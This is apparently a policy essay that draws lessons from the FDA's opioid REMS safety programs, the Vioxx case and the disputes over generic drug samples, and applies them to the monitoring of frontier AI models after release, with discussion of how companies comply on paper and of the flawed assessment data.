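# What the failures of FDA opioid safety programs teach about monitoring frontier AI models after release

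## How drugs and frontier AI models are overseen after release

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medicine in the United States. After approving a drug, it can order further studies and demand new warnings. Since 2008 it has also been able to require the manufacturer to run a safety program, known in law as a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). In 2011 and 2012, during an epidemic of overdoses, the FDA approved two of these programs for strong opioid painkillers. For years afterwards, neither the agency nor the manufacturers could show that the programs worked.

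Governments now have a related problem with artificial intelligence. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level at the time of its release, and people use it for purposes that nobody can list in advance. Testing before release leaves questions open, so someone has to monitor the model afterwards, and the company that knows the most about the product also profits from it. The United States has regulated drugs under that arrangement for decades, and extensive records show where it failed.

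### What approval leaves open

A company usually tests a new drug on people in three phases, the last of which enrols hundreds or thousands of patients. *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (National Academies, 2017) cites a review in which two-thirds of new drugs were approved on the basis of trials lasting six months or less, and about a third on the basis of a single main trial. Trials also leave out many of the people who will later take the drug. For example, the main trial of one long-acting form of the opioid hydrocodone included only patients with lower back pain, and none with cancer or arthritis, who may also receive opioids. It compared the drug only with a placebo.

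A small trial can miss a rare harm. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000. In a trial of 3,000 patients, the chance of seeing no such death is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 74 percent. If two million people then take the drug, about 200 of them will die from it. A trial can also be too short, since a harm that takes a year and a half to build up will not appear in a six-month trial, however many patients enrol.

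Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that the FDA approved in May 1999, was the case that moved Congress to act. *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004), the record of a Senate Finance Committee hearing, gives the dates. In March 2000 the manufacturer, Merck, finished a trial in which heart attacks were five times as common among patients on Vioxx as among patients on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck gave the findings to the FDA that June and argued that naproxen had protected the comparison group. The label did not change for another 22 months, until April 2002, and Merck went on marketing the drug aggressively in the meantime. According to the chronology in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*, a further trial in 2004 compared Vioxx with a placebo and found more heart attacks and strokes after 18 months of treatment, which naproxen could not explain.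 Merck withdrew the drug in the same month as that finding.

The number of people Vioxx harmed is less certain. David Graham, an FDA drug-safety scientist, told the senators that it had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He applied the risks seen in Merck's own trials to the population that took the drug, so the range depends on how well trial patients represent ordinary ones. An earlier study he had led, using patient records, gave nearly 28,000, which he called extremely conservative. Even that number is very large for a drug that people took for joint pain. The FDA's acting head criticised Graham the day before the hearing, and news reports said the agency had described him as a maverick.

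Graham also testified that Merck had seen a raised heart attack risk in a study before approval, but the first label did not mention it. He said the 2002 label change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. The problem was partly a lack of knowledge, which better trials might fix, and partly that the FDA had little to use except a warning that doctors could disregard.

Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. When the House passed its version that July, by 403 votes to 16, Congressman Gene Green tied the bill directly to Vioxx in *FDA Reform* (2007). Until then, companies had carried out post-approval studies voluntarily, according to *Congress Passes Food and Drug Administration Amendments of 2007* (2007), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The Act let the FDA require those studies and a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy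 (REMS), and fine companies that broke the new safety rules.

The REMS power had a second purpose. *Don't sell out safety* (Worthy, 2016), an article from an advocacy group that defends the programs, stresses that a REMS lets the FDA approve a drug it would otherwise have to refuse on safety grounds. The safety program is then one of the conditions for being on the market. If the program fails and the drug stays on the market, the company has had the benefit of approval without the safeguard that justified it.

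### The tools the FDA has after approval

The agency's main means of following a drug once patients are taking it are these:

- An adverse event report records that harm followed the use of a drug, whether or not the drug caused it.
- A label change adds newly found risks to the prescribing information, with a boxed warning for the gravest.
- A postmarketing requirement is a study that the FDA orders the manufacturer to carry out after approval.
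- A REMS obliges the manufacturer to run a safety program that goes beyond the label.
- Review of promotion lets the FDA police false or misleading advertising to doctors and patients.

Nearly all of this oversight depends on the manufacturer. Companies must pass on any report of a serious and unexpected harm to the FDA within 15 days, whereas doctors and patients report only if they choose to, and they rarely do. Companies also carry out the required studies and are mainly responsible for keeping a brand-name drug's label up to date. The reports often lack the detail needed to judge whether the drug caused the harm, and they don't show how many people took the drug without harm.

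The Sentinel System, which grew out of a pilot in 2008, lets the FDA look for signs of a suspected drug risk without waiting for a company to report. An independent contractor runs the system and searches electronic health data from many sources. In 2017, the National Academies considered it promising but found that it had not yet made drug safety assessment fast.

### The REMS cycle

A REMS begins when the FDA decides, at approval or later, that a drug's label is not enough to manage its risks. The agency weighs how serious the disease is, how much good the drug is likely to do, how many people will take it and for how long, and how bad the known or suspected harms are. It then sets the requirements, and the manufacturer writes a plan with goals, measures for reaching them and a method of assessment. The FDA approves the plan.

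REMS measures vary widely in strength. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* (Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes the lightest as a guide for patients and a plan for informing doctors. The stricter measures, which the law calls "elements to assure safe use", can include training and certification for prescribers, limits on which pharmacies may dispense the drug, or a registry of every patient. In May 2023, 63 drugs or drug classes had a REMS, and 59 of those programs included stricter measures.

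The manufacturer then carries out the plan. The plan depends mostly on doctors and pharmacists changing their behaviour, but the legal duty falls on the manufacturer. It must therefore answer for the conduct of professionals it does not employ, while usually trying to sell them the same drug.

The manufacturer then reports to the FDA on whether its program is meeting its goals, in a document called the REMS assessment. For the two opioid programs, assessments were due six months and twelve months after approval, and every year after that. An assessment may contain surveys of what prescribers know, audits of pharmacies and other participants, and data on overdoses or other harm. The main official review of the opioid programs is *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), from the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), to which the FDA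 belongs. It reports that FDA staff verify what the companies send, including statistical analyses. Checking a company's figures is different from choosing what to measure and collecting the data.

Last, the FDA reviews the assessment, with a target of six months, and decides whether to change the program. It can add requirements, drop them or end the REMS; in 2011 it began releasing 145 of the 222 programs it had first authorised. Then the cycle starts again. If a problem begins just after one annual report, the next report is a year away and the review can take another six months, so eighteen months can pass even when everyone is on schedule.

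Companies that make the same kind of drug may run one program together, called a shared-system REMS, and pool their data. This saves doctors and pharmacies from dealing with a separate program for each brand. But the Inspector General's office found that pooled figures can hide a problem with one company's product.

Evidence from other drugs is mixed on whether these programs change what doctors do. The National Academies cite a rigorous study in which the REMS for a blood-platelet drug, Promacta, reduced off-label use, meaning prescriptions (generally legal) for a purpose or patient that the approval does not cover. For Tracleer, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, researchers found that many patients were not getting the liver tests its program required. Most of the 31 physicians whom Sarpatwari and colleagues interviewed about four further drugs thought the programs had little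 effect on their practice, often because they would have taken the same precautions anyway. Those physicians were mostly specialists at academic hospitals, where one would not expect the worst prescribing.

### The two opioid programs

The first program covered fast-acting fentanyl, which FDA documents call transmucosal immediate-release fentanyl, or TIRF. These lozenges, tablets, films and sprays deliver the drug through the lining of the mouth or nose. They are 50 to 100 times as powerful as morphine, and the FDA approved them only for opioid-tolerant patients with breakthrough cancer pain, which flares up suddenly despite regular pain medicine. Opioid-tolerant patients take enough opioids each day that a dose that could be fatal to anyone else is less likely to stop their breathing.

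The FDA approved the fentanyl REMS in 2011, for five drugs from four manufacturers. The program was restrictive, requiring prescribers and pharmacies to train and enrol, and each patient to sign a form acknowledging the risks. Its stated goals included keeping the drugs to suitable patients and preventing unsafe switches between products. The body absorbs the products differently, so a safe dose of one may be too much of another.

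The second program, approved in 2012, covered extended-release and long-acting (ER/LA) opioids such as OxyContin, which treat pain severe enough to need medication around the clock. Its market was far bigger than the first program's, with 16 drugs from 8 manufacturers at the start and 67 drugs from 33 manufacturers by 2017. It aimed to reduce addiction, overdose and death from inappropriate prescribing and misuse while keeping the drugs available to patients in pain. Its main tool, voluntary courses for doctors on safe prescribing, was much weaker than that goal required. Manufacturers paid for the courses, and independent education providers designed them around the FDA's core messages.

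Both programs began late in the opioid crisis. The CDC, the federal public health agency, estimates that about 806,000 people in the United States died of overdoses involving prescription or illegal opioids between 1999 and 2023. Prescription opioids drove the first rise in deaths, heroin drove the second from 2010, and illegally made fentanyl drove the third from 2013. Deaths have since fallen. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, puts overdose deaths from all drugs at nearly 68,000 in the year to March 2026, about 9,500 fewer than the year before.

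Both programs started just as opioid prescribing peaked and deaths were shifting towards street drugs, which no REMS covers. National death counts after 2012 are therefore not enough on their own to judge whether either program helped.

Both programs still exist in altered form. The manufacturers stopped making fast-acting fentanyl on September 30, 2024. According to the FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines* (2024), the program for these drugs takes no new enrolments but stays in place for as long as their approvals do. The long-acting opioid program expanded in September 2018 to cover all opioid painkillers for outpatients, but it still does not require prescribers to take the training, according to the FDA's *Opioid Analgesic Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*.

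### Why some harms from frontier models appear only in use

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on frontier models. The company that trains such a model and offers it for use is its developer. Before release, developers run evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it responds to dangerous requests. Evaluations also have a sampling problem. A drug trial at least tests the drug for the use on its label, but a general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses.

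*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that a frontier model's capabilities depend on its context, how users word their requests, and the tools and other software around it. A customer may connect a model to a web browser or a company database long after the developer has finished testing. The paper also reports that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

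Other harms come from the number of users. Suppose a model has a slight bias against certain names when it ranks job applications. At a single employer this is an ordinary case of discrimination, but if hundreds of employers use the same model, the same people may be rejected everywhere they apply. An evaluation before release might detect the bias, but it could not measure how many employers rely on the model, because they adopt it only after release.

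### Three kinds of information after release

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and reviewing evidence on how people use a released model and what harm follows. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts that evidence into three kinds.

Integration and usage data show which companies build on a model, in which industries and regions, and how heavily they use it. Model hosts, the firms whose computers run the model, usually hold this data. Application data show what people do with a particular product, such as screening CVs or asking for medical advice, and whether the product lets the model act through other software. The makers of the applications usually hold this data. Impact and incident data cover accidents, near misses and wider effects on society, and come from incident reports, surveys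 of affected people and economic statistics. The rough counterparts for a drug would be sales records, prescribing records and adverse event reports.

Stein and colleagues argue that the value comes from combining the three. Fifty reports of bad medical advice from a chatbot would suggest a much higher rate of bad advice if a thousand people had asked it medical questions than if ten million had, and incident reports alone don't show how many people asked. They also cite the FDA as a precedent because it links doctors' observations to effects across the population and can respond with a new warning or a withdrawal. The precedent is fair for drugs in general, but the opioid programs fit it much less well.

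Who holds the data on a model's use depends on how the developer releases it. OpenAI trains and hosts the models behind ChatGPT and runs the application, so it can see most of how they are used. When Duolingo, the language-learning company, builds a product on an OpenAI model, the usage data is split between the two companies, and Duolingo and its users may expect privacy from OpenAI. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and there may be no central record of use. Governments see little of this data unless companies volunteer it or a law, such as the European Union's AI Act, requires them to report it.

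## What counts as evading a duty that follows approval

A company evades a duty that follows approval when the duty is binding and the company appears to comply, but it knowingly defeats the duty's purpose while keeping the benefit of approval. The definition has to be testable against evidence, because a safety duty can also fail when the company has done nothing dishonest, and a company can meet every deadline and still defeat the duty.

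Suppose a regulator lets an AI developer release a model on condition that the developer investigates every complaint of serious harm within 30 days. The developer evades this duty if it closes each complaint on day 29 with a standard letter and its managers know that nobody has looked into any of them. Its records show that it met every deadline, but the regulator learns nothing about harm.

With small changes, the example would no longer be evasion. If the developer lets complaints pile up and its own records show the backlog, it is in open breach, and the regulator can see this and act. If staff investigate every complaint properly, but injured people rarely complain because they don't realise a model was involved, the duty fails even though the developer has met it. If an investigation finds a serious fault and the regulator takes a year to read the file, the regulator is to blame for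 the delay. If the regulator drops the duty because its officials have come to treat the industry's interests as their own, that is regulatory capture. The developer may have lobbied for this, but it is not evading the duty, because the duty no longer exists.

Capture is hard to establish because a regulator that decides in an industry's favour usually has a respectable reason. In 2016, for example, the FDA's outside advisers voted almost unanimously for compulsory training of doctors who prescribe long-acting opioids. The FDA declined, citing patients' access to the drugs and the burden on health care. Manufacturers may well have welcomed the decision, but the law on these programs, *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* in the U.S. Code, requires the FDA to avoid undue burdens on access and to minimize the burden on the health system as far as practicable. The decision is therefore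 weak evidence of capture, even if it was a mistake.

### Creative and cosmetic compliance

Two bodies of legal scholarship deal with companies that comply only on paper. McBarnet's *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001) draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators about tax avoidance and creative accounting. Some people comply willingly, some complain but comply, and some break the law. Others, if they can afford the lawyers, practise what she calls creative compliance, rearranging their affairs to fit the letter of a rule while defeating the policy behind it.

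One of her examples concerns national insurance, a British payroll tax. Financial firms avoided it by paying bonuses in shares, which the tax did not cover. The government then extended the tax to anything traded on a recognised exchange, so firms began paying in fine wine, which was not traded on one but which employees could also sell immediately for cash.

Nobody in that story lied, and that makes creative compliance hard to punish. A regulator must contest the company's claim to be complying before it can impose a sanction, and often nobody does. Even a company that loses in court usually escapes the stigma of fraud, because it made a legal argument.

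McBarnet is also not very hopeful about replacing detailed rules with a broad principle. From 1991, a British accounting panel could reject accounts that followed every rule but did not give a "true and fair view". A decade later, it had never used this power against creative compliance. Regulators feared losing in court and setting a bad precedent, and some thought the power too drastic. Companies also asked for guidance on how regulators would apply such principles, and the guidance gave them new rules to work around.

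Cosmetic compliance is a different problem. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) examined the many areas of American law that reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance program. It found little evidence that such programs reduce misconduct. A company can easily copy the outward signs of an effective program, and courts and regulators struggle to judge afterwards whether it worked. A firm might choose a useless program because breaking the law is profitable when penalties are low or detection is poor, or because its managers gain from misconduct while the company bears most of the losses.

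Krawiec does not think most managers are cynical. Companies that are truly committed to obeying the law also buy elaborate programs, because courts treat companies without them harshly. An ineffective program is therefore poor evidence of bad intent.

The definition of evasion draws on both creative compliance and cosmetic compliance. Creative compliance can meet the definition without any deceit. The firms paying in wine knew what they were doing, and the only dispute was over what the law covered. Cosmetic compliance gives the appearance of compliance, but it is unclear whether anyone knew that the appearance was false.

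### Two opioid cases

The makers of long-acting opioids missed their targets for training prescribers by more than half, but they reported the shortfall to the FDA themselves. An assessment that honestly reports failure still satisfies the duty to report. On the training targets, at least, there was no appearance of compliance.

The FDA told the HHS Office of Inspector General that opioid manufacturers had made a good-faith effort to meet the programs' requirements. As of September 2019, it had not determined that there were violations of either opioid REMS. It added that a program sometimes misses its goals through no fault of the manufacturer, and that in such cases it would generally modify the program.

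The FDA's statement counts against a charge of evasion, though not decisively. The FDA had approved and supervised both programs, so it was partly judging its own work. The statement covered dozens of companies at once, so it is weak evidence about any one of them. It also concerned the REMS requirements, not how the companies sold their drugs, and the Inspector General's office noted alongside it that some manufacturers had marketed opioids deceptively.

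Even a repeated fault can have an innocent explanation. In September 2016 the makers of long-acting opioids submitted an assessment that used methods the FDA had already found inadequate. But the FDA had taken more than a year to review the previous assessment and had sent its objections only five weeks before. The Inspector General's office thought that was too little time for the companies to change their methods.

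Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, is a much clearer case. In a 2020 guilty plea, it admitted misleading the Drug Enforcement Administration about its program to prevent diversion, the movement of prescription drugs into illegal use. The admission establishes that Purdue acted knowingly, which is usually the hardest part to prove. But the plea concerned a duty to a different agency under a different law, so it does not establish that Purdue evaded its REMS.

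### Safety restrictions as a reason to refuse rivals

The best-documented misuse of REMS restrictions had little to do with opioids. Before the FDA approves a generic drug, the maker must usually show that it delivers the same amount of active ingredient in the same time as the original. According to *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D., on new agency efforts* (2018), the tests generally require 1,500 to 5,000 units of the brand-name drug. A generic company would normally buy these from a wholesaler, but if a REMS restricts the drug to certified pharmacies, the company may have to ask the brand-name manufacturer, its future competitor, for them.

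Some brand-name makers answered that their REMS prohibited the sale, or set conditions that generic companies found impossible to meet. They could also stall later, because a generic drug under a strict REMS generally had to join a shared system with the original before the FDA could approve it. In interviews for the Government Accountability Office's *Generic Drug Development* (2019), one generic company said brand-name makers would not meet it to negotiate, and another said its talks lasted almost two years.

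The REMS statute forbids companies to use the stricter measures to "block or delay approval" of a generic drug. According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), brand-name makers responded that a generic company might handle the drug unsafely, and that they themselves might be liable if its product injured someone. The safety argument had some basis, since one of the disputed drugs was Thalomid, a brand of thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects.

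The FDA found a way to test the safety argument. It would review a generic company's study plans and, if the protections matched those in the REMS, write to the brand-name maker that the REMS did not prevent it from selling samples to that company. By May 2018 the FDA had received more than 150 inquiries from generic developers about access to samples and had issued 21 of these letters. A company that kept citing its REMS after receiving a letter could hardly claim to have misunderstood what the REMS required. Some generic makers reported that brand-name companies did keep citing it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016). But the letters did not require anyone to sell, and three of the four generic companies that GAO interviewed said they were not useful. Three of the five brand-name companies said the letters had addressed their safety concerns, as one would expect if those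 concerns were genuine.

The generic maker Mylan, which had been trying to develop a version of Thalomid since 2003, sued the drug's manufacturer, Celgene, over Thalomid and a related drug, Revlimid. Mylan alleged that Celgene had used REMS as a "pretext" for withholding samples even after the FDA accepted Mylan's safety plans, according to the FDA Law Blog's *New Jersey District Court Issues First Written Opinion in REMS Antitrust Litigation* (2015). The judge let the monopolisation claims proceed. In June 2024, the same federal court dismissed a separate complaint that purchasers had brought over the two drugs, which included a claim that Celgene had wrongly refused to deal. Sanofi's *Defendants' Notice of Supplemental Authority in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2024) cites that ruling in Sanofi's defence against a suit by Mylan. Both decisions came before any trial, and neither settled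 why Celgene had withheld samples.

The wider evidence has similar gaps. The FDA did not verify the complaints it received. Its public list in February 2019 named 54 drugs, 29 of which had no REMS limits on distribution, so companies evidently had other ways of keeping samples from rivals. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, had supported generic makers in two court cases but had brought none of its own. The usual figure for the cost, $5.4 billion a year, comes from a study that the generic industry sponsored. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2017) explains that this figure also counts restricted distribution outside REMS.

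The duty at stake was the ban on blocking competitors. The restrictions may have continued to protect patients, which made them a good excuse for breaking it. McBarnet describes a close parallel in which Australian barristers who owed millions in tax used bankruptcy law to avoid tax law, declaring themselves bankrupt amid suspicion that their assets had stayed in the family. Where a brand-name maker kept citing its REMS after an FDA letter, all the conditions in the definition of evasion appear to be met. The remaining cases lack proof of what the company knew.

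Congress dealt with that difficulty by making knowledge matter less. The CREATES Act became law on December 20, 2019, as part of a spending package. It also amended the shared-system rule (Covington, *CREATES Act Becomes Law*, 2020). Coleman, an FDA lawyer, describes the procedure in the presentation *Overview*. For a drug whose REMS has the stricter measures, the generic company first asks the FDA to authorise the purchase, and the FDA has 120 days to answer. Once the brand-name maker has both the request and the authorisation, it has 31 days to deliver enough of the drug on ordinary commercial terms. If it doesn't, the generic company can sue.

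The generic company has to prove that it asked properly for the samples and did not get them, but it need not show why. The brand-name maker has a few defences, such as having no stock. If it loses, the court orders it to sell the samples and awards legal costs. The court can also award a further payment, meant to be large enough to deter, if the maker delayed without a legitimate business reason or disobeyed the order to sell. Motive matters only for this payment, which cannot exceed the maker's revenue from the drug during the delay.

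Companies adapt to rules like this, and some did so before the Act passed. In November 2019 Gottlieb, who had left the FDA, said brand-name makers had mostly given up REMS abuse and shifted to commercial tactics, according to Citeline's *Gottlieb*.

### Why the difference matters for design

The REMS record shows failure more often than proven evasion. The two need different remedies, because a rule against deceit does not fix a bad measure. Even if every maker of long-acting opioids had been candid and had met every training target, the FDA would not have known whether the training prevented any overdoses, because so much else was changing at the time. A better measure could have helped with that, but it would not protect against a company that falsifies the results.

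CREATES suggests a third option when intent is hard to prove, which is to write the duty so that intent hardly matters. In theory, this worked for drug samples because delivery within 31 days is easy to verify. A duty to reduce overdoses is harder to verify, and a strict penalty for failing to meet it would punish honest companies as well as dishonest ones.

The evidence on how post-approval duties fail can be sorted into six routes. A company can take any of them innocently or knowingly, so showing that it took one does not show evasion.

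- **Influencing the duty's terms.** The company helps to shape or soften the duty. Lobbying before a duty exists is not evasion, but it can make evasion easier later. Krawiec points out that the bargaining continues while officials implement and enforce an incomplete law.
- **Substituting a proxy.** The company reports something easy to count, such as people trained, in place of the outcome that matters.
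- **Controlling the data.** The company collects, selects or pools the evidence by which the regulator will judge it.
- **Selling against the program.** The company's sales staff encourage the use that its safety program is supposed to limit.
- **Delaying studies.** A required study arrives late or never, and the product stays on sale in the meantime.
- **Absorbing the penalty.** The company pays the fine and carries on, because the conduct earns more than the fine costs.

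## The long-acting opioid program, which measured training instead of harm

The stated goal of the program for long-acting opioids was to prevent addiction, overdoses and deaths. Five years in, the FDA knew how many doctors had taken a course on safe prescribing, but not whether the courses had prevented any of these harms. The program used training as a proxy for its goal, though neither the agency nor the manufacturers had established that training reduced the harms. Much of this problem resulted from choices the FDA made before the program began, against the advice of its own outside experts.

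### Setting the terms, 2009 to 2012

In February 2009 the FDA told the makers of long-acting opioids that their drugs would need a REMS. It then held a series of public meetings and received 2,617 comments, according to its slides on the program's history, *Development of the 2012 Extended Release and Long-Acting (ER/LA) Opioid Analgesic REMS*. Many commenters wanted doctors to have training but disagreed about making it compulsory. One worry was that some doctors would choose not to prescribe the drugs if every prescriber had to enrol and every pharmacist had to check the enrolment before filling a prescription.

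The draft that the FDA took to its advisers in July 2010 avoided that problem. Manufacturers would have to show that prescribers had received training and learned from it, but doctors who skipped the training could still prescribe, as BioCentury reported in *FDA panel wants stricter opioid REMS*. The advisers rejected the plan 25 to 10 and called for a compulsory program, according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Opioid Abuse Proposal Said to Be Too Weak* (2010). Those who voted against it agreed that the whole class of drugs needed a REMS but thought this one was too weak to affect misuse.

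The FDA kept the training voluntary anyway. A REMS places duties on drug companies, so the agency could compel doctors only indirectly, by making companies and pharmacies turn away prescriptions from those without training. Doctors also need a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to prescribe controlled drugs, and in April 2011 the Obama administration proposed making training a condition of that registration. The FDA supported the proposal, but the REMS requirements it sent manufacturers that month did not make training compulsory.

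The agency approved the program in July 2012. The trade publication Pink Sheet had already warned, in *Opioid Class-Wide REMS May Launch Without Element To Monitor Prescribing*, that some measures of the program's effectiveness might not be ready in time. The program started without any way to link a doctor's training to that doctor's later prescriptions.

### McKinsey's work for Purdue and for the FDA

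While the FDA was working out these terms, the consulting firm McKinsey was advising Purdue on how to resist them. In 2009 it suggested that Purdue "band together" with other opioid makers and "defend against strict treatment by the FDA", or bring legal claims against the agency. The documents containing this advice appear in *The Firm and the FDA* (2022), an interim report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform.

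In early 2011 the FDA hired McKinsey for $1.8 million to help redesign the office that handled many of its new powers over drugs already on sale, including REMS. Four of the nine consultants on the contract were also working for Purdue. One of them, a partner, spent part of that time on a Purdue project that used hair tests to support the company's safety case for a new version of OxyContin. The project aimed partly to judge whether OxyContin's REMS was meeting its goals.

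McKinsey gave the committee no evidence that it had ever told the FDA about its opioid clients. In its *Statement on report by the US House Committee on Oversight and Reform* (2022), McKinsey replied that its FDA work concerned administration and operations, and that it had not advised the agency on regulatory decisions or particular drugs. That reply does not resolve the conflict of interest, because the firm's contract included defining the office's strategic goals on drug safety.

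But the committee's main findings do not include any change that McKinsey made to the opioid program. McKinsey's FDA contract also seems not to be the reason training was voluntary, since the FDA's draft had already made it so in July 2010, about six months before the contract began. In 2009 McKinsey advised Purdue on fighting a duty that did not yet exist, so that advice was not evasion. McKinsey may have broken the rules for federal contractors by not disclosing its conflict of interest, but that would not be a breach of Purdue's REMS.

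### The Johns Hopkins review

The most detailed account of the program's results comes from records the FDA had not published. Heyward, Olson and colleagues (2019) reviewed the manufacturers' annual assessments and the FDA's replies in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The group, based mainly at Johns Hopkins University, requested these documents under the Freedom of Information Act in September 2012. The FDA sent 5,963 pages in mid-2018 and another 3,776 after an appeal.

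Two researchers indexed all 9,739 pages. For each element of the program that the companies had to assess, the team recorded how the companies had studied it, what they found, whether the FDA considered the data sufficient, and how the agency responded.

Some of the authors had interests in the matter. One was the FDA's principal deputy commissioner while the agency was drafting the program, and later served as an unpaid witness for Baltimore in its lawsuit against opioid makers. Another had co-founded a consultancy whose clients included plaintiffs in opioid cases. The FDA had also redacted some of the material. But the main finding rests on the agency's own written reviews, and the HHS Office of Inspector General separately examined the same assessments and came to a similar conclusion.

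The FDA and the manufacturers had agreed on eight elements. The table shows what Heyward and colleagues found about each one at the 36-month and 48-month reviews. The FDA reached the same verdicts in both reviews.

| Element | Target | Could the FDA evaluate it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers trained | 60 percent within four years | Yes | None |
| Audits of courses | All courses follow the FDA's outline and disclose funding | Yes | None |
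| Prescribers' knowledge | A minimum test score | No | Trained and untrained groups were not comparable |
| Patients' knowledge | A minimum test score | No | Respondents did not resemble typical patients |
| Overdoses, deaths and other harm | No number | No | No link between training and outcomes |
| Amount prescribed | No number | No | The decline began before the program |
| Prescribing to unsuitable patients | No number | No | Data could not show whether a prescription was appropriate |
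| Patients' access to the drugs | No number | No | Surveys alone could not answer the question |

The FDA could evaluate only the number of prescribers trained and the audits of their courses, the two elements least directly connected to patients. The elements on harm, prescribing and access had no numerical targets, so even with perfect data the agency would have had no agreed standard for judging whether the program had done enough.

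The audited courses generally covered what the FDA wanted, and between 69 and 90 percent of them met every requirement, depending on the year. The others failed to disclose their commercial funding or to resolve financial conflicts of interest. The manufacturers said these lapses had not materially changed what the courses taught.

The FDA estimated that long-acting opioids had 320,000 prescribers in a year, and it wanted 60 percent of them, or 192,000, to complete a training course. By the 60-month assessment, 88,316 had done so, which was 46 percent of the target but only 27.6 percent of all prescribers. Even if the companies had met the target, 128,000 prescribers would have had no training under the program. When training is voluntary, the least careful prescribers may well be among those who skip it.

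The manufacturers blamed competition from other opioid courses and confusion about which courses counted. They also said that many doctors finished a course without taking the final test. After the 24-month assessment they promised a campaign to publicise the courses, but at 60 months they still had not run it.

### Why the outcome data settled nothing

To look for an effect on harm, the manufacturers mostly compared national or state figures from before and after the program began, and they reported falls in both prescribing and overdoses. FDA staff explained at a public workshop, recorded in the FDA's *Evaluating the Effect of the Opioid Analgesics Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (2020), that this method was weak because many of the declines had started before doctors could take the first course. For example, calls to poison centres about abuse of long-acting opioids were already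 falling, and they did not fall faster afterwards.

Comparison with other drugs did not support the manufacturers' case. In the 60-month data, prescribing of long-acting opioids was 6.9 percent lower than before the program, but prescribing of immediate-release opioids, which the program did not cover, was 15.6 percent lower.

These figures do not show that the training failed, either. At the time of the FDA's analysis, only about 20 percent of prescribers had completed a course. If a course reduced each doctor's risky prescribing by a tenth, and trained and untrained doctors prescribed equal amounts, the national total would fall by only 2 percent. That would be very hard to detect while state laws, new guidelines and public alarm were also reducing risky prescribing. Training could even make the numbers look worse when it helped, because a patient who has learned the signs of an overdose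 may be more likely to call a poison centre.

The prescribing data also did not show which prescriptions were appropriate. Still, insurance claims suggested that between 27 and 46 percent of patients who received products meant for opioid-tolerant people, depending on the drug, were not tolerant. The FDA thought claims data might overstate how many patients were tolerant, in which case the true percentages were even higher. But nobody could tell whether trained or untrained doctors had written those prescriptions.

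The surveys of doctors had different faults. At 48 months the manufacturers invited about 20,200 prescribers and received 631 complete responses, or roughly 3 percent. Doctors who had taken a course scored 85 percent on average, and the comparison group scored 80 percent. No one had tested the trained doctors beforehand, so the five-point gap could reflect the training, or more knowledgeable doctors could have been more likely to sign up for courses and answer surveys. In addition, 108 of the 331 doctors in the comparison group said they had already taken training that met the program's requirements, which would tend to make the gap look smaller than it was. Because these problems could bias the result in opposite directions, the FDA could not interpret the difference.

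The FDA and the manufacturers had defined adequate knowledge as a score of 80 percent in each subject, but the comparison group already scored 80 percent overall. A passing score was therefore poor evidence that the course had taught a doctor anything.

Patient surveys became less informative over time. The response rate fell from 21.5 percent at 24 months to 3.4 percent at 60 months, and those who replied were more likely to be white and well educated than most people taking the drugs.

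The most serious gap was that no assessment in those five years compared prescribing or patient outcomes between doctors who had taken the training and doctors who had not. Pink Sheet's *Opioid Continuing Education Rules Hamper REMS Assessments* reported that the manufacturers did not have the names of the people who completed the courses. Independent education providers ran the courses, partly to keep drug companies from influencing them. This was sensible, but it separated the records of who had taken the training from the records of prescribing and patient outcomes, and an evaluation needed both. An independent body could have held both sets and given the companies and the FDA only the results.

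### Studies that would have worked

In its 36-month review, the FDA suggested improving the studies by following doctors before and after training and comparing them with doctors who had not taken part. Its outside advisers, meeting in May 2016, also wanted studies that tracked people over time, and possibly a randomised trial, according to Pink Sheet's *REMS Assessment Challenges Shine Through In Opioids Review*.

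One suitable method is difference-in-differences. Suppose that trained doctors wrote 90 risky prescriptions a month before the course and 70 afterwards, while similar untrained doctors went from 110 to 98. Prescriptions fell by 20 in the trained group and 12 in the untrained group, so the estimated effect of the course is a reduction of 8 a month. This calculation allows for different starting levels and for any trend that affected both groups equally. It would still mislead if the doctors who signed up were already planning to change their prescribing.

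A randomised trial would deal with that objection. The course was voluntary, but organisers could have chosen at random which doctors to invite early, then compared the later prescribing of everyone invited with that of everyone not yet invited. This method works even if many of the invited doctors never attend, provided that enough do.

Caleb Alexander, senior author on the Johns Hopkins review, described other study designs at the FDA workshop. Researchers could have compared doctors who took the courses early with those who took them later. They could also have worked inside a single hospital system, where records are more complete, or focused on the doctors and patients at highest risk. He accepted that none of these studies would be perfect, but argued that regulators do not demand perfect evidence elsewhere. For instance, the trials the FDA uses to approve drugs do not represent the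 whole country, and a study in one health system may not either.

### Late reviews

The manufacturers could have improved their methods only if the FDA had told them what was wrong in time to fix it. The annual cycle depended on the agency answering each assessment before the next was due, but by 2016 the FDA was no longer doing so.

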